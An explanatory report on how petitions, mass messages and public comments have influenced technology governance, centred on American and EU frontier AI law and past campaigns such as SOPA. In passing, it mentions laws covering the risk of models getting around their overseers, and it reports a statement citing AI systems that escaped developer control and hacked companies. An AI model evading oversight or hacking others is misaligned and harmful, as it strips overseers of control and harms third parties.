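# Which channels of ordinary citizen influence have shaped technology governance

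## What counts as citizen influence, and which AI decisions it would have to change

Citizen influence on technology governance is the effect that people outside government and industry have on how a society develops and uses a technology. Since the 1960s, citizens have petitioned against nuclear plants, boycotted genetically engineered food, sent regulators millions of comments about internet rules, sued over surveillance and voted on AI data centres. Technology governance includes laws, licences and companies' own choices about what to build, test and sell.

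Ordinary citizens here are people without public office, large wealth, a position in the company concerned or recognised expertise, who act alone or through groups they join. A channel is a route by which they try to change a decision. Many advocacy organisations depend on paid specialists and a few big donors, so how far they represent ordinary citizens is a matter of degree. But leaving them out would exclude most of what citizens have achieved, since individuals rarely see a lawsuit or a bill through by themselves.

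Every channel has a target, the body whose decision would have to change. It may be a company. In 1991 the software firm Lotus cancelled a CD-ROM of marketing data on American households after about 30,000 people asked it to remove their names. It may be a legislature. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time, which a small number of companies build), lists the campaign groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's source. That law also makes an agency a target, because any member of the public may report a serious AI incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The target may also be a court. On 12 November 2026 a coalition of online-safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies and asked a court to halt further development, a case covered in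 LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Or it may be a local council. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group holding up signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

### Why influence is hard to detect

Of these examples, only the Lotus case has an outcome that is easy to credit to the people who complained, because the company named public concern about privacy among its reasons. The evidence is usually much less clear. A campaign influenced a decision only if the decision would have been different without it, and nobody can observe that counterfactual.

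Three campaign groups sponsored California's SB 53, which became law, but their influence is hard to separate from other causes. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then turned to a panel of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The panel published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and the legislature cited it in the new law's opening findings. Another finding, in the copy of the statute kept in the AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), says that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the safety frameworks that the law now requires. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* also describes much of the statute as codifying what the big companies already claim to do. Since the law was in line with the campaigners' demands, the experts'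 advice and the companies' existing practices, one can plausibly credit the campaigners with at most some share of what the statute added to voluntary practice: compulsion, fines and protection for whistleblowers.

The anti-nuclear movement poses the same problem on a larger scale. American utilities stopped ordering new reactors in 1978, after years of protest but also of rising construction costs and slowing growth in electricity demand. The accident at Three Mile Island happened later, in March 1979, so it cannot be the whole explanation either.

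The record also overrepresents successful campaigns, because people write books about them, while campaigns that faded leave little trace. Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this bias by sampling 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington, regardless of outcome, and following each for four years. Policy did not change at all on more than half of them.

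Campaigners with small budgets will also sensibly target a company that is already wavering or a legislator who already half agrees, so their success rate overstates what the same channel could do against a determined opponent. Other groups take on hopeless causes for the publicity, and their success rate understates it. Citizens can also have influence without acting, as when a company drops a product because it expects an outcry, and this leaves no event to record.

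Powerful allies are perhaps the most common reason it is hard to tell whether citizens influenced a decision. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. Parents' groups and AI safety campaigners had fought the moratorium, but so had 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who were defending their own powers and had far better access to senators. It is unclear whether the vote would have gone the same way without the citizens.

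### Whose preferences policy follows

Single cases rarely settle such questions, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many decisions. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known attempt in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years. They used the answers by income to estimate support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for economic elites. They also measured whether 43 powerful interest groups and industries leaned for or against each change.

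Each of the three measures predicted policy on its own. Going from the bottom to the top of each scale raised the estimated probability of adoption by 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for elites and 0.59 for interest groups. Gilens and Page then put all three into one model, which estimated the effect of each while holding the other two constant. The estimates changed little for elites (0.76) and interest groups (0.56), but fell to 0.03 for average citizens, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found a strong bias towards the status quo. When about 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened about 43 per cent of the time.

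The published replies mostly accept the data and dispute the reading.

- Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, went back to the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the middle and of the affluent agreed on about nine in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent, which is hardly a rout.
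- Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that the two groups tend to rank policies in much the same order, so that a government following the rich would still deliver roughly what the middle wants.
- Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, objected to the statistics. Middle and elite opinion correlate at 0.78 in these data, and simulations suggested that a model of this kind would understate the effect of average citizens even if they had some. The full model also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

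Gilens (2015) argued in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that people have no influence if they get what they want only when the affluent happen to want it too.

The critics have the stronger case on whether the middle class usually lives under policies it likes. Gilens and Page address a different question, whether middle-class opinion causes policy, but their two measures overlap so heavily that their near-zero estimate deserves less confidence than its fame suggests. The safer conclusion is that majority opinion alone has little influence on policy, and even less when wealthy people and organised industries oppose it.

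When Gilens and Page split the interest groups in two, mass-membership organisations had a measurable effect of 0.24, against 0.43 for business groups. The near-zero figure, by contrast, describes opinions that people give to pollsters. The study covers only federal policy, not the decisions companies make for themselves, which include most decisions about frontier AI.

### Four levels of outcome and five questions

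Winning can mean very different things, and campaigners and their targets both have reasons to blur the difference. Outcomes fall on a scale of four levels:

- Acknowledgement: the target replies, or mentions the concern in public, and does nothing else.
- Procedural concession: the target opens a hearing, a consultation or a review, or puts off its decision.
- Changed decision: the target does something it would otherwise not have done.
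- Lasting change: the new decision outlives the attention that produced it, through later elections, court rulings or changes of company strategy.

A channel is symbolic if citizens who use it usually get an acknowledgement or a procedural response but rarely change a decision. A symbolic channel may still be worth using, for example because it recruits people who later use a stronger one.

Five questions help to predict where on the scale a channel will tend to land:

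- Is there a duty to answer, meaning a legal or formal obligation on the target to respond to what citizens submit?
- Has the result binding force, so that the target must comply whatever it prefers?
- What is the channel's reach, that is, which decisions about the technology can it affect?
- How fast does it work, compared with the decision it is meant to change?
- Does the result last?

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" incident reports from developers but "may review" those from the public. New York's law makes the same distinction. Citizens in either state can therefore file reports, but the office does not have to read them.

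### Where frontier AI can be changed, and who decides

Whether citizens influence frontier AI depends on whether they change decisions about financing, data centres and chips, training, testing and internal use, release, or customer contracts. California, New York and Illinois now have laws that cover some of these decisions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027, according to the amended text published by the New York State Senate.

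The California and New York laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and the heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

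Financing is the first decision, because the others depend on it. Investors, boards and the large technology companies that fund the developers decide this under ordinary company and securities law. The AI statutes give the public no say in it. The closest they come is a clause in the RAISE Act that requires a privately held large developer to tell the state who owns 5 per cent or more of it.

Public authorities first become involved in decisions about data centres and chips. Developers and cloud companies pick the sites, but they need zoning approval, power and often water, and in some places residents have been able to vote on the matter. The federal government controls chip exports. None of these rules covers what the developer will train in the data centre.

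The developer alone decides on training, and no American law requires it to get a licence first. New York comes closest. From 2027 a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This is only a registration requirement, since the act sets out no safety test that an applicant could fail. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or knowing that it will, but this rule does not require it to wait for permission.

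Testing and internal use are harder for outsiders to see. A company can use a finished model for its own research and engineering for as long as it likes before releasing it to customers. Both state laws require a large developer to explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around its overseers, and to send the state summaries of its assessments every three months. A developer can set another "reasonable schedule" itself in California, but needs the agreement of the state's office in New York. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so citizens can read how a company says it will manage the risk but not what its assessments found.

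At the federal level, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 only asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework as voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House settled the details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This makes it difficult for citizens to lobby over the terms.

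Release is the best-regulated point, and here too the company decides. In California and New York, it must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. The report must summarize the company's risk assessments and any outside evaluators' part in them, but the company may redact trade secrets and security details. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. It must also follow its own framework, which makes the laws stronger than a duty to publish alone, but the company writes that framework and can change it if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties in California, and New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue. New York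 seems to intend to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports a dedicated team, announced on 17 November.

Neither state can stop a release. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that pose certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing it, and the amended act has no such bar, so anyone who assessed the campaign for the bill in the summer of 2025 would have overestimated the campaign's influence.

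The EU has gone further. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Those powers apply to models on the European market, so a system that a company in California keeps for its own use may not be covered.

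Finally, developers and their customers agree by contract on what a model may be used for, and governments are among the larger customers. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a federal purchasing decision can override a state safety duty.

All the state rules are under threat of preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides state or local rules. California's own SB 53 preempts any city or county rule adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which takes that subject away from local councils. SB 53 also yields to any federal law that preempts it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government that has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Several drafts in Congress would turn that opposition into law.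 A bipartisan House proposal of June 2026, reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would suspend state laws "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A Senate draft in September would replace state AI laws with a duty of care for companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That would be the first American power to stop a release. These were two of dozens of AI bills then before Congress, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. No federal statute had displaced the state laws when New York began registering developers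 in November.

### How frontier AI differs from older technologies

Opponents of a nuclear plant in the United States could object before construction began, because the utility had to apply publicly for a construction permit and people whose interests it affected could ask for a hearing. Developers of genetically engineered crops in Europe likewise need authorisation before they plant or sell them. Licensing of this kind creates a date, a file and an official who must decide, and several of the older channels depend on all three. A frontier training run has none of these, and the public may first learn of the model when it launches.

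Because there are so few developers, a campaign has only a few companies to persuade, and a change at one of them affects a large part of the field. But these companies are private and have no general duty to hear the public, and each can argue that if it holds back, the others will not. Local refusal also achieves less against AI than against a nuclear reactor, because a town that refuses a reactor at least keeps it out of that town, while a developer refused a data centre can train the same model elsewhere.

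Speed may be the most serious difference. New York's RAISE Act starts to apply eighteen months after the legislature voted on it, and developers release several generations of models in that time. California's lawmakers evidently saw this problem, since SB 53 requires a yearly review of whether its definitions still fit the technology. The American Enterprise Institute argues that this pace favors mandatory transparency over detailed rules, which would soon be out of date. That is a fair point about rules, but transparency mostly gives citizens information about decisions already taken, and they need another channel if they want to act on it.

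### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults that the research centre AP-NORC conducted on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and a similar share said it should prioritise protecting workers.

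When the poll was taken, no American law in force allowed a government to slow the development of a frontier model on safety grounds. One would expect this gap between public opinion and law from Gilens and Page's findings, since the opinion is widespread but unorganised, and acting on it would be costly to a powerful industry. The parties don't offer an obvious way to close the gap either, as 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 52 per cent chose the federal government when asked which level of government should take the lead in regulating AI.

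Respondents to the AP-NORC poll could call every goal important, so their answers do not show how much growth, convenience or advantage over China they would give up for a slower pace, or whether the issue would change their vote.

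## Petitions and mass messages to lawmakers

People who sign a petition or write to a legislator do so on their own initiative, whereas poll respondents answer because a pollster contacted them. Petitions and messages are therefore somewhat better evidence than polls that people care about an issue. Legislators can use them to judge roughly how many people care and, from the effort involved, how much. A signature takes a few seconds, so it shows little about how strongly someone feels, while a phone call or a letter in the sender's own words shows more. Legislators also want to know whether the senders live in their district, which national petitions often don't show.

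Lawmakers don't have to act on petitions or mass messages. The First Amendment protects the right of Americans to petition their government, but in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) the Supreme Court held that officials have no constitutional duty to listen or respond. Signatures can force a public vote in some American states and cities, and regulators must consider public comments, such as the millions they received on net neutrality, but a petition to a lawmaker creates neither obligation. Some governments have tried to make up for this with official petition sites, where a set number of signatures triggers a reply or a debate.

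### Thresholds for a reply

The White House site We the People, the UK Parliament's e-petitions and the European Citizens' Initiative all work this way, with very different thresholds.

| | We the People | UK Parliament e-petitions | European Citizens' Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| In operation | 2011 to 2021 | Since 2015 in the present form | Since 2012 |
| Signatures needed | 100,000 in 30 days (from 2013) | 10,000 for a reply and 100,000 for a possible debate, in six months | One million in 12 months, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries |
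| What they trigger | A written reply from the White House | A written reply from the government; a committee considers a debate | A meeting with the European Commission, a hearing in the European Parliament and a formal reply within six months |
| Basis of the duty to answer | White House policy | Parliamentary and government practice | EU law |

The American site had the weakest foundation because the White House could drop its promise to reply at any time. It first promised a reply at 5,000 signatures, then raised the threshold to 25,000 within weeks and to 100,000 in January 2013. The Biden administration closed the site when it took office.

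British governments often answer petitions by restating their policy. More than half a million people signed a 2025 petition to repeal the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and other websites, and the government replied that it had no plans to do so. Nearly three million signed another that year against digital identity cards and got a similar answer. In January 2026 ministers dropped their plan to make digital ID compulsory for proving the right to work, but by then opposition parties and some Labour MPs had attacked the scheme and it had lost support in the polls, so the petition was only part of the reason.

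The European procedure is much harder to use but gives citizens more in return. The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, must publish what it will do or why it will do nothing. It may still refuse to act, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019.

In 2017, more than a million people signed an initiative against glyphosate, a weedkiller that many farmers outside Europe spray on genetically engineered crops. They wanted the EU to ban the substance, stop relying on unpublished industry studies when it approves pesticides, and set binding targets for reducing pesticide use. In its reply that December, the Commission refused the ban and the targets but promised a law on the transparency of industry studies. The EU adopted that law in 2019, and companies that seek approval for a pesticide or a genetically engineered food must now disclose their safety studies early in the process. The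 signers had won a lasting change in how the EU assesses such products, although journalists, members of the European Parliament and litigants had also been pressing for the studies. The Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for another ten years in 2023.

Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against facial recognition and other biometric surveillance in public places, fell far short of the million signatures that would have required the European Commission to reply. The EU's AI Act nevertheless restricts police use of live facial recognition. The campaign's member groups had also lobbied the European Parliament directly, which voted for a full ban in 2023. National governments then negotiated this down to a ban with exceptions. If citizens influenced that outcome, they probably did so through those groups, because the petition drew so few signatures.

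### The phone-unlocking petition

American carriers used to sell phones with a software lock that tied them to one network. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including a phone's software, unless the Librarian of Congress grants an exemption. The Librarian reviews these exemptions every three years and had allowed unlocking since 2006. In October 2012 the Librarian ended that exemption for phones bought from late January 2013 onwards.

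That January the internet activist Sina Khanifar started a petition on We the People to make unlocking legal again, and 114,000 people signed it within 30 days. According to the White House's *Here's How Cell Phone Unlocking Became Legal* (2014), officials brought together more than half a dozen agencies and endorsed the petition. They then worked with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the carriers on a voluntary agreement, while the chairmen of the House and Senate judiciary committees introduced a bill. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and President Obama signed it on 1 August 2014, about eighteen months after the petition began.

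The decision changed, but the petitioners were asking people who largely agreed with them. During the 2012 review, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had already advised the Librarian to keep the exemption. Small carriers wanted customers to be able to bring their old phones, and large carriers conceded enough to sign the voluntary agreement. The White House replied within two weeks, which would have been difficult if officials had still disagreed among themselves. The petition's main effect was probably to move a minor copyright question up the agenda and make the administration commit itself publicly.

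The fix was also narrow. Congress restored the old exemption but left the underlying ban in place, so the right to unlock still depends on the Librarian's review every three years. It directed the Librarian to decide whether to cover tablets and other wireless devices. Consumers benefited only if their phone was compatible with another network and they had complied with their contract. The Librarian was due to review the question in 2015 anyway, and allowed unlocking of both phones and tablets that year. If that decision would have been the same without the petition, the petition restored the right a little over a year early.

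The White House called this the first time that a petition on the site had led to a legislative fix. By then people had put 22 million signatures on more than 350,000 petitions, so about 0.0003 per cent of petitions had led to one.

That rate makes petitioning look more hopeless than it is. The average petition had about 63 signatures, so most attracted little support, and it is fairer to compare the successful petition with others of similar size. Twenty-two million signatures are enough for at most 192 petitions of 114,000, so the success rate among petitions at least that large was no lower than one in 192, or about half of one per cent. The rate also counts only laws, although the administration could grant some requests without Congress, and it includes requests that no government would have granted, such as building a Death Star. But the target of the one successful petition already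 agreed with it, and nobody with much power objected strongly. The chance of success against a determined opponent was presumably lower, though how much lower cannot be calculated from the site's totals.

### The protests against SOPA and PIPA

A year before the phone-unlocking petition, citizens sent messages to Congress about the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's version, the Protect IP Act (PIPA). Both would have given prosecutors and copyright holders new ways to cut off foreign websites that they accused of piracy. Hollywood, the recording industry, the US Chamber of Commerce and many members of both parties supported the legislation. Opponents feared that the bills would lead to censorship and make the internet less secure.

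On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia and many other websites shut down for a day or put up protest notices, and asked their visitors to contact Congress. *SOPA Blackout Was Biggest Online Protest In History, Backers Say* (New, 2012) gives the protesters' preliminary count of more than 115,000 websites, 10 million petition signatures, 3 million emails and 100,000 phone calls. The organisers had every reason to prefer large figures, but these are at least plausible. A hundred thousand calls come to nearly 190 for each member of Congress, which fits the organisers' report that many offices' phone lines failed that day.

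The campaign group Fight for the Future also counted the senators who opposed PIPA. Its tally rose from five at the start of the year to at least 36, including five or six former cosponsors of the bill. That was still a few short of the 41 needed to block it, since ending debate takes 60 votes. But two days after the blackout, the Senate's leaders postponed the vote due on 24 January, and Congress never took up either bill again.

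The bills were already in trouble before the blackout. In the week before, their main sponsors had offered to drop or delay the provisions for blocking domain names, which internet engineers had called dangerous. On 14 January, the White House had responded to petitions on We the People by saying it would not support a bill that threatened free expression or the security of the internet. But the size and timing of the senators' shift are hard to explain without the protest. When a former cosponsor publicly changes sides during a flood of calls, that is about as good as evidence of influence gets in this kind of history.

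It is less clear whose influence this was. Many people credit Google and Wikipedia, with some reason. Four of the country's ten most popular websites took part. Google reported about seven million signatures on its own petition, which would be most of the ten million, and Wikipedia reported that eight million readers had looked up their representatives' contact details through its blackout page. Google also had lobbyists in Washington and money at stake. On this view, one rich industry defeated another, and the public played only a minor part.

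*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) offers the best evidence against this. The researchers collected 9,757 online stories about the bills and a predecessor, published between September 2010 and the end of January 2012. They mapped the links between the sites, read the texts and conducted informal interviews. They found that small technology publications, campaign groups and individuals did most of the early scrutiny, and that traditional media amplified their work. Busier sites drew attention to obscure ones with expertise in the subject, which the researchers call an "attention backbone". The opposition ranged from Tea Party groups to liberals, and it had been growing for more than a year before Google and Wikipedia joined the blackout.

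Wikipedia is also a poor example of corporate power, because a non-profit foundation runs it and some 1,800 volunteer editors and readers joined the discussion that led to the blackout.

A map of links can show who raised an argument and how it spread, but not what made a senator change sides. It therefore refutes the claim that Google invented the opposition, but leaves open whether the protest would have failed without Google. Most plausibly, small groups and individuals made the case over many months, and the large websites then turned it into millions of messages in a single day. Without those websites, the senators would still have faced well-informed opposition, but probably not enough calls to break their phone systems.

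Benkler and colleagues doubt that the pattern will generalise. SOPA concerned technology, which interested the people who were best at organising online, and the protesters only had to block one bill in a system with many points at which bills can be blocked. Citizens who want governments to restrain frontier AI mostly need to get a new law past those same points. Campaigners trying to stop Congress from preempting state AI laws are an exception, since they need to block a bill, as SOPA's opponents did. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on such laws in 2025 suggests that this is easier. These campaigners may not have the same allies, though, since Google, which opposed SOPA, is now a leading frontier developer.

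### Do messages from constituents change votes?

Too much happened in January 2012 to isolate the effect of the calls and emails. Field experiments can isolate the effect of such messages on a smaller scale, because researchers randomly choose which legislators hear from their constituents. Any later difference in voting between the two groups, beyond what chance would produce, is due to the messages.

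*Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan 2009) reports an early experiment in which supporters of a bill for smoke-free workplaces emailed a randomly chosen group of legislators in the New Hampshire House. Those legislators became substantially more likely to vote for the bill. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole 2015) describes a similar test in Michigan, where the state's 148 legislators were randomly assigned either to receive constituents' phone calls about an anti-bullying bill or to a control group. The calls raised the probability of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points, a large effect for such an inexpensive tactic and enough to decide many close votes.

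The messages may work because they tell legislators something they did not know. Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested this more directly in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* They surveyed New Mexico residents about a spending proposal in 2008 and sent half the members of the state House the results for their own districts. Those members were more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wished. But when Kalla and Porter offered state legislators reports on opinion in their districts, in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), few opened them. Legislators who were offered the reports judged public opinion no more accurately than those who were not.

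These results justify some optimism about state legislatures, which have also passed America's frontier AI laws. State legislators have small staffs and get little mail on most bills, so a few dozen calls stand out. Members of Congress get far more mail, and their staff tend to group identical emails and report a total. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that studies how Congress works, staff have repeatedly rated personal messages as more influential than form letters.

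The experiments also dealt with single bills on which many legislators could vote either way with little political risk. On AI, a member may have to weigh the calls against pressure from party leaders, the president and a wealthy industry. Messages also cannot change how members vote on a bill if the leadership never schedules a vote.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the ban bill

The Statement on Superintelligence is the nearest thing to a mass petition for a ban in frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably,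 and "strong public buy-in". The first signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, eight Nobel laureates, and figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

The current number of signatures is uncertain because the Future of Life Institute has published two conflicting totals. The petition's own page, *Statement on Superintelligence*, lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's online list of open letters gives 134,015. The petition almost stopped growing after its first weeks if the lower figure is right, and has about doubled since then if the higher one is. Either total would be small for a worldwide petition about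 human survival, and neither obliges any official to respond.

Eleven months after the Statement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill with much the same aim. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow a government. Development of advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the agency before development and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This would extend regulation to training, which American law now leaves to the developer. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

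The documents show that Sanders knew the Statement's text six months before the ban bill, but not that the petition led to the bill. The best evidence is in an earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March and which would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes safety laws. In its findings, he quoted the Statement's demand almost in full and attributed it to Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders", but did not mention the tens of thousands of ordinary people who signed it. He also quoted *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the institute's open letter of March 2023, and described its signers as business leaders, scientists and academics.

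Sanders had other reasons to want a ban. In May 2026, in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he called for progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence and cited warnings from American and Chinese scientists he had brought together at the Capitol. On 3 September, he and Casar announced the ban bill in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They cited recent cases in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies, and the developers' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. The announcement does not mention the Statement. Sanders also spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute. His speech confirms a connection to the institute, but it came too late to explain the bill.

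The Statement probably made it easier for politicians to call for a ban on superintelligence, and its famous signers probably mattered more to Sanders than the number of people who signed. No evidence suggests that the bill would have been different if only the experts had signed. Even so, Sanders may well have had the wider public in mind. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) presents the bill as a sign that he sees an audience for much more aggressive policy, but he could have learned that from polls rather than from the signatures.

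Introducing a bill is still far from changing a decision. The measure faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### When the signers build the technology

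A letter with far fewer signers got a faster response. *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, in The Next Web, reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. The letter asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other co-founders. A day later, there were 1,224 signers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer thezvi.

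Within a week, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, declared his support. His office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) refers to "serious warnings from the people building them". The Statement on Superintelligence had at least sixty times as many signatures as the employees' letter had on its first day, but few of its signers could speak with the authority of people who build the technology.

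Employees have several kinds of leverage that the public lacks. They know what the models can do before anyone outside the company does. Their employers need them and would find them expensive to replace. When executives sign too, politicians learn that the industry may not fight the proposal, which removes the strongest reason for Congress to avoid it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the need to slow development with White House officials, whom few petitioners can reach.

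The companies' involvement also makes the letter hard to classify as citizen influence, because it was partly a company position that staff had signed. The letter also asked for much less than the public petition did. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers wanted help building tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or a ban, so a company can support the letter's request while continuing to train larger models.

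Politicians' support for the letter has not led to binding rules either. On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, which Common Dreams notes would be voluntary.

Citizens who lack an engineer's leverage can still make better use of their influence as voters. Team Human's pledge, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, began circulating in autumn 2026 and calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Its backers include online video creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers between them. Signers give a postal code so that the organisers can send each signature to the signer's own representative. This makes the pledge more like the constituent messages that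 worked in New Hampshire and Michigan, although a standard text still carries less weight than a personal call. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, plans to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Signatures from such a form do not count towards a European Citizens' Initiative, so even a million of them would not oblige the European Commission to reply.

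## Public comments on proposed rules

Congress leaves much of technology policy to federal agencies, which fill in the details by writing binding rules. Before adopting a rule, an agency must normally publish a draft and let anyone comment on it. Unlike a legislator who receives a petition, the agency must consider the comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency fails to do so.

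### From proposal to court

Lawyers call the procedure notice-and-comment. It goes back to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and has six steps:

1. The agency drafts a rule under a power that Congress has given it. Its lawyers and the White House budget office check that it has this power, according to EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, a guide by an environmental research group.
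2. The agency publishes the draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It also opens a docket, an online file that holds the draft and the technical analyses behind it.
3. Anyone may send comments to the docket, usually for 30 to 60 days.
4. The agency sorts the comments, decides whether to change the draft, and writes answers to the significant points.
5. It publishes the final rule with its reasons and its answers.
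6. People and companies whom the rule harms may challenge it in court. Judges can set it aside if the agency exceeded its powers, reasoned badly or left a significant comment unanswered.

An agency can skip the comment period if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use that exception to repeal rules they considered unlawful. A president can also issue executive orders without consulting anyone.

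### Why one objection can outweigh a million letters

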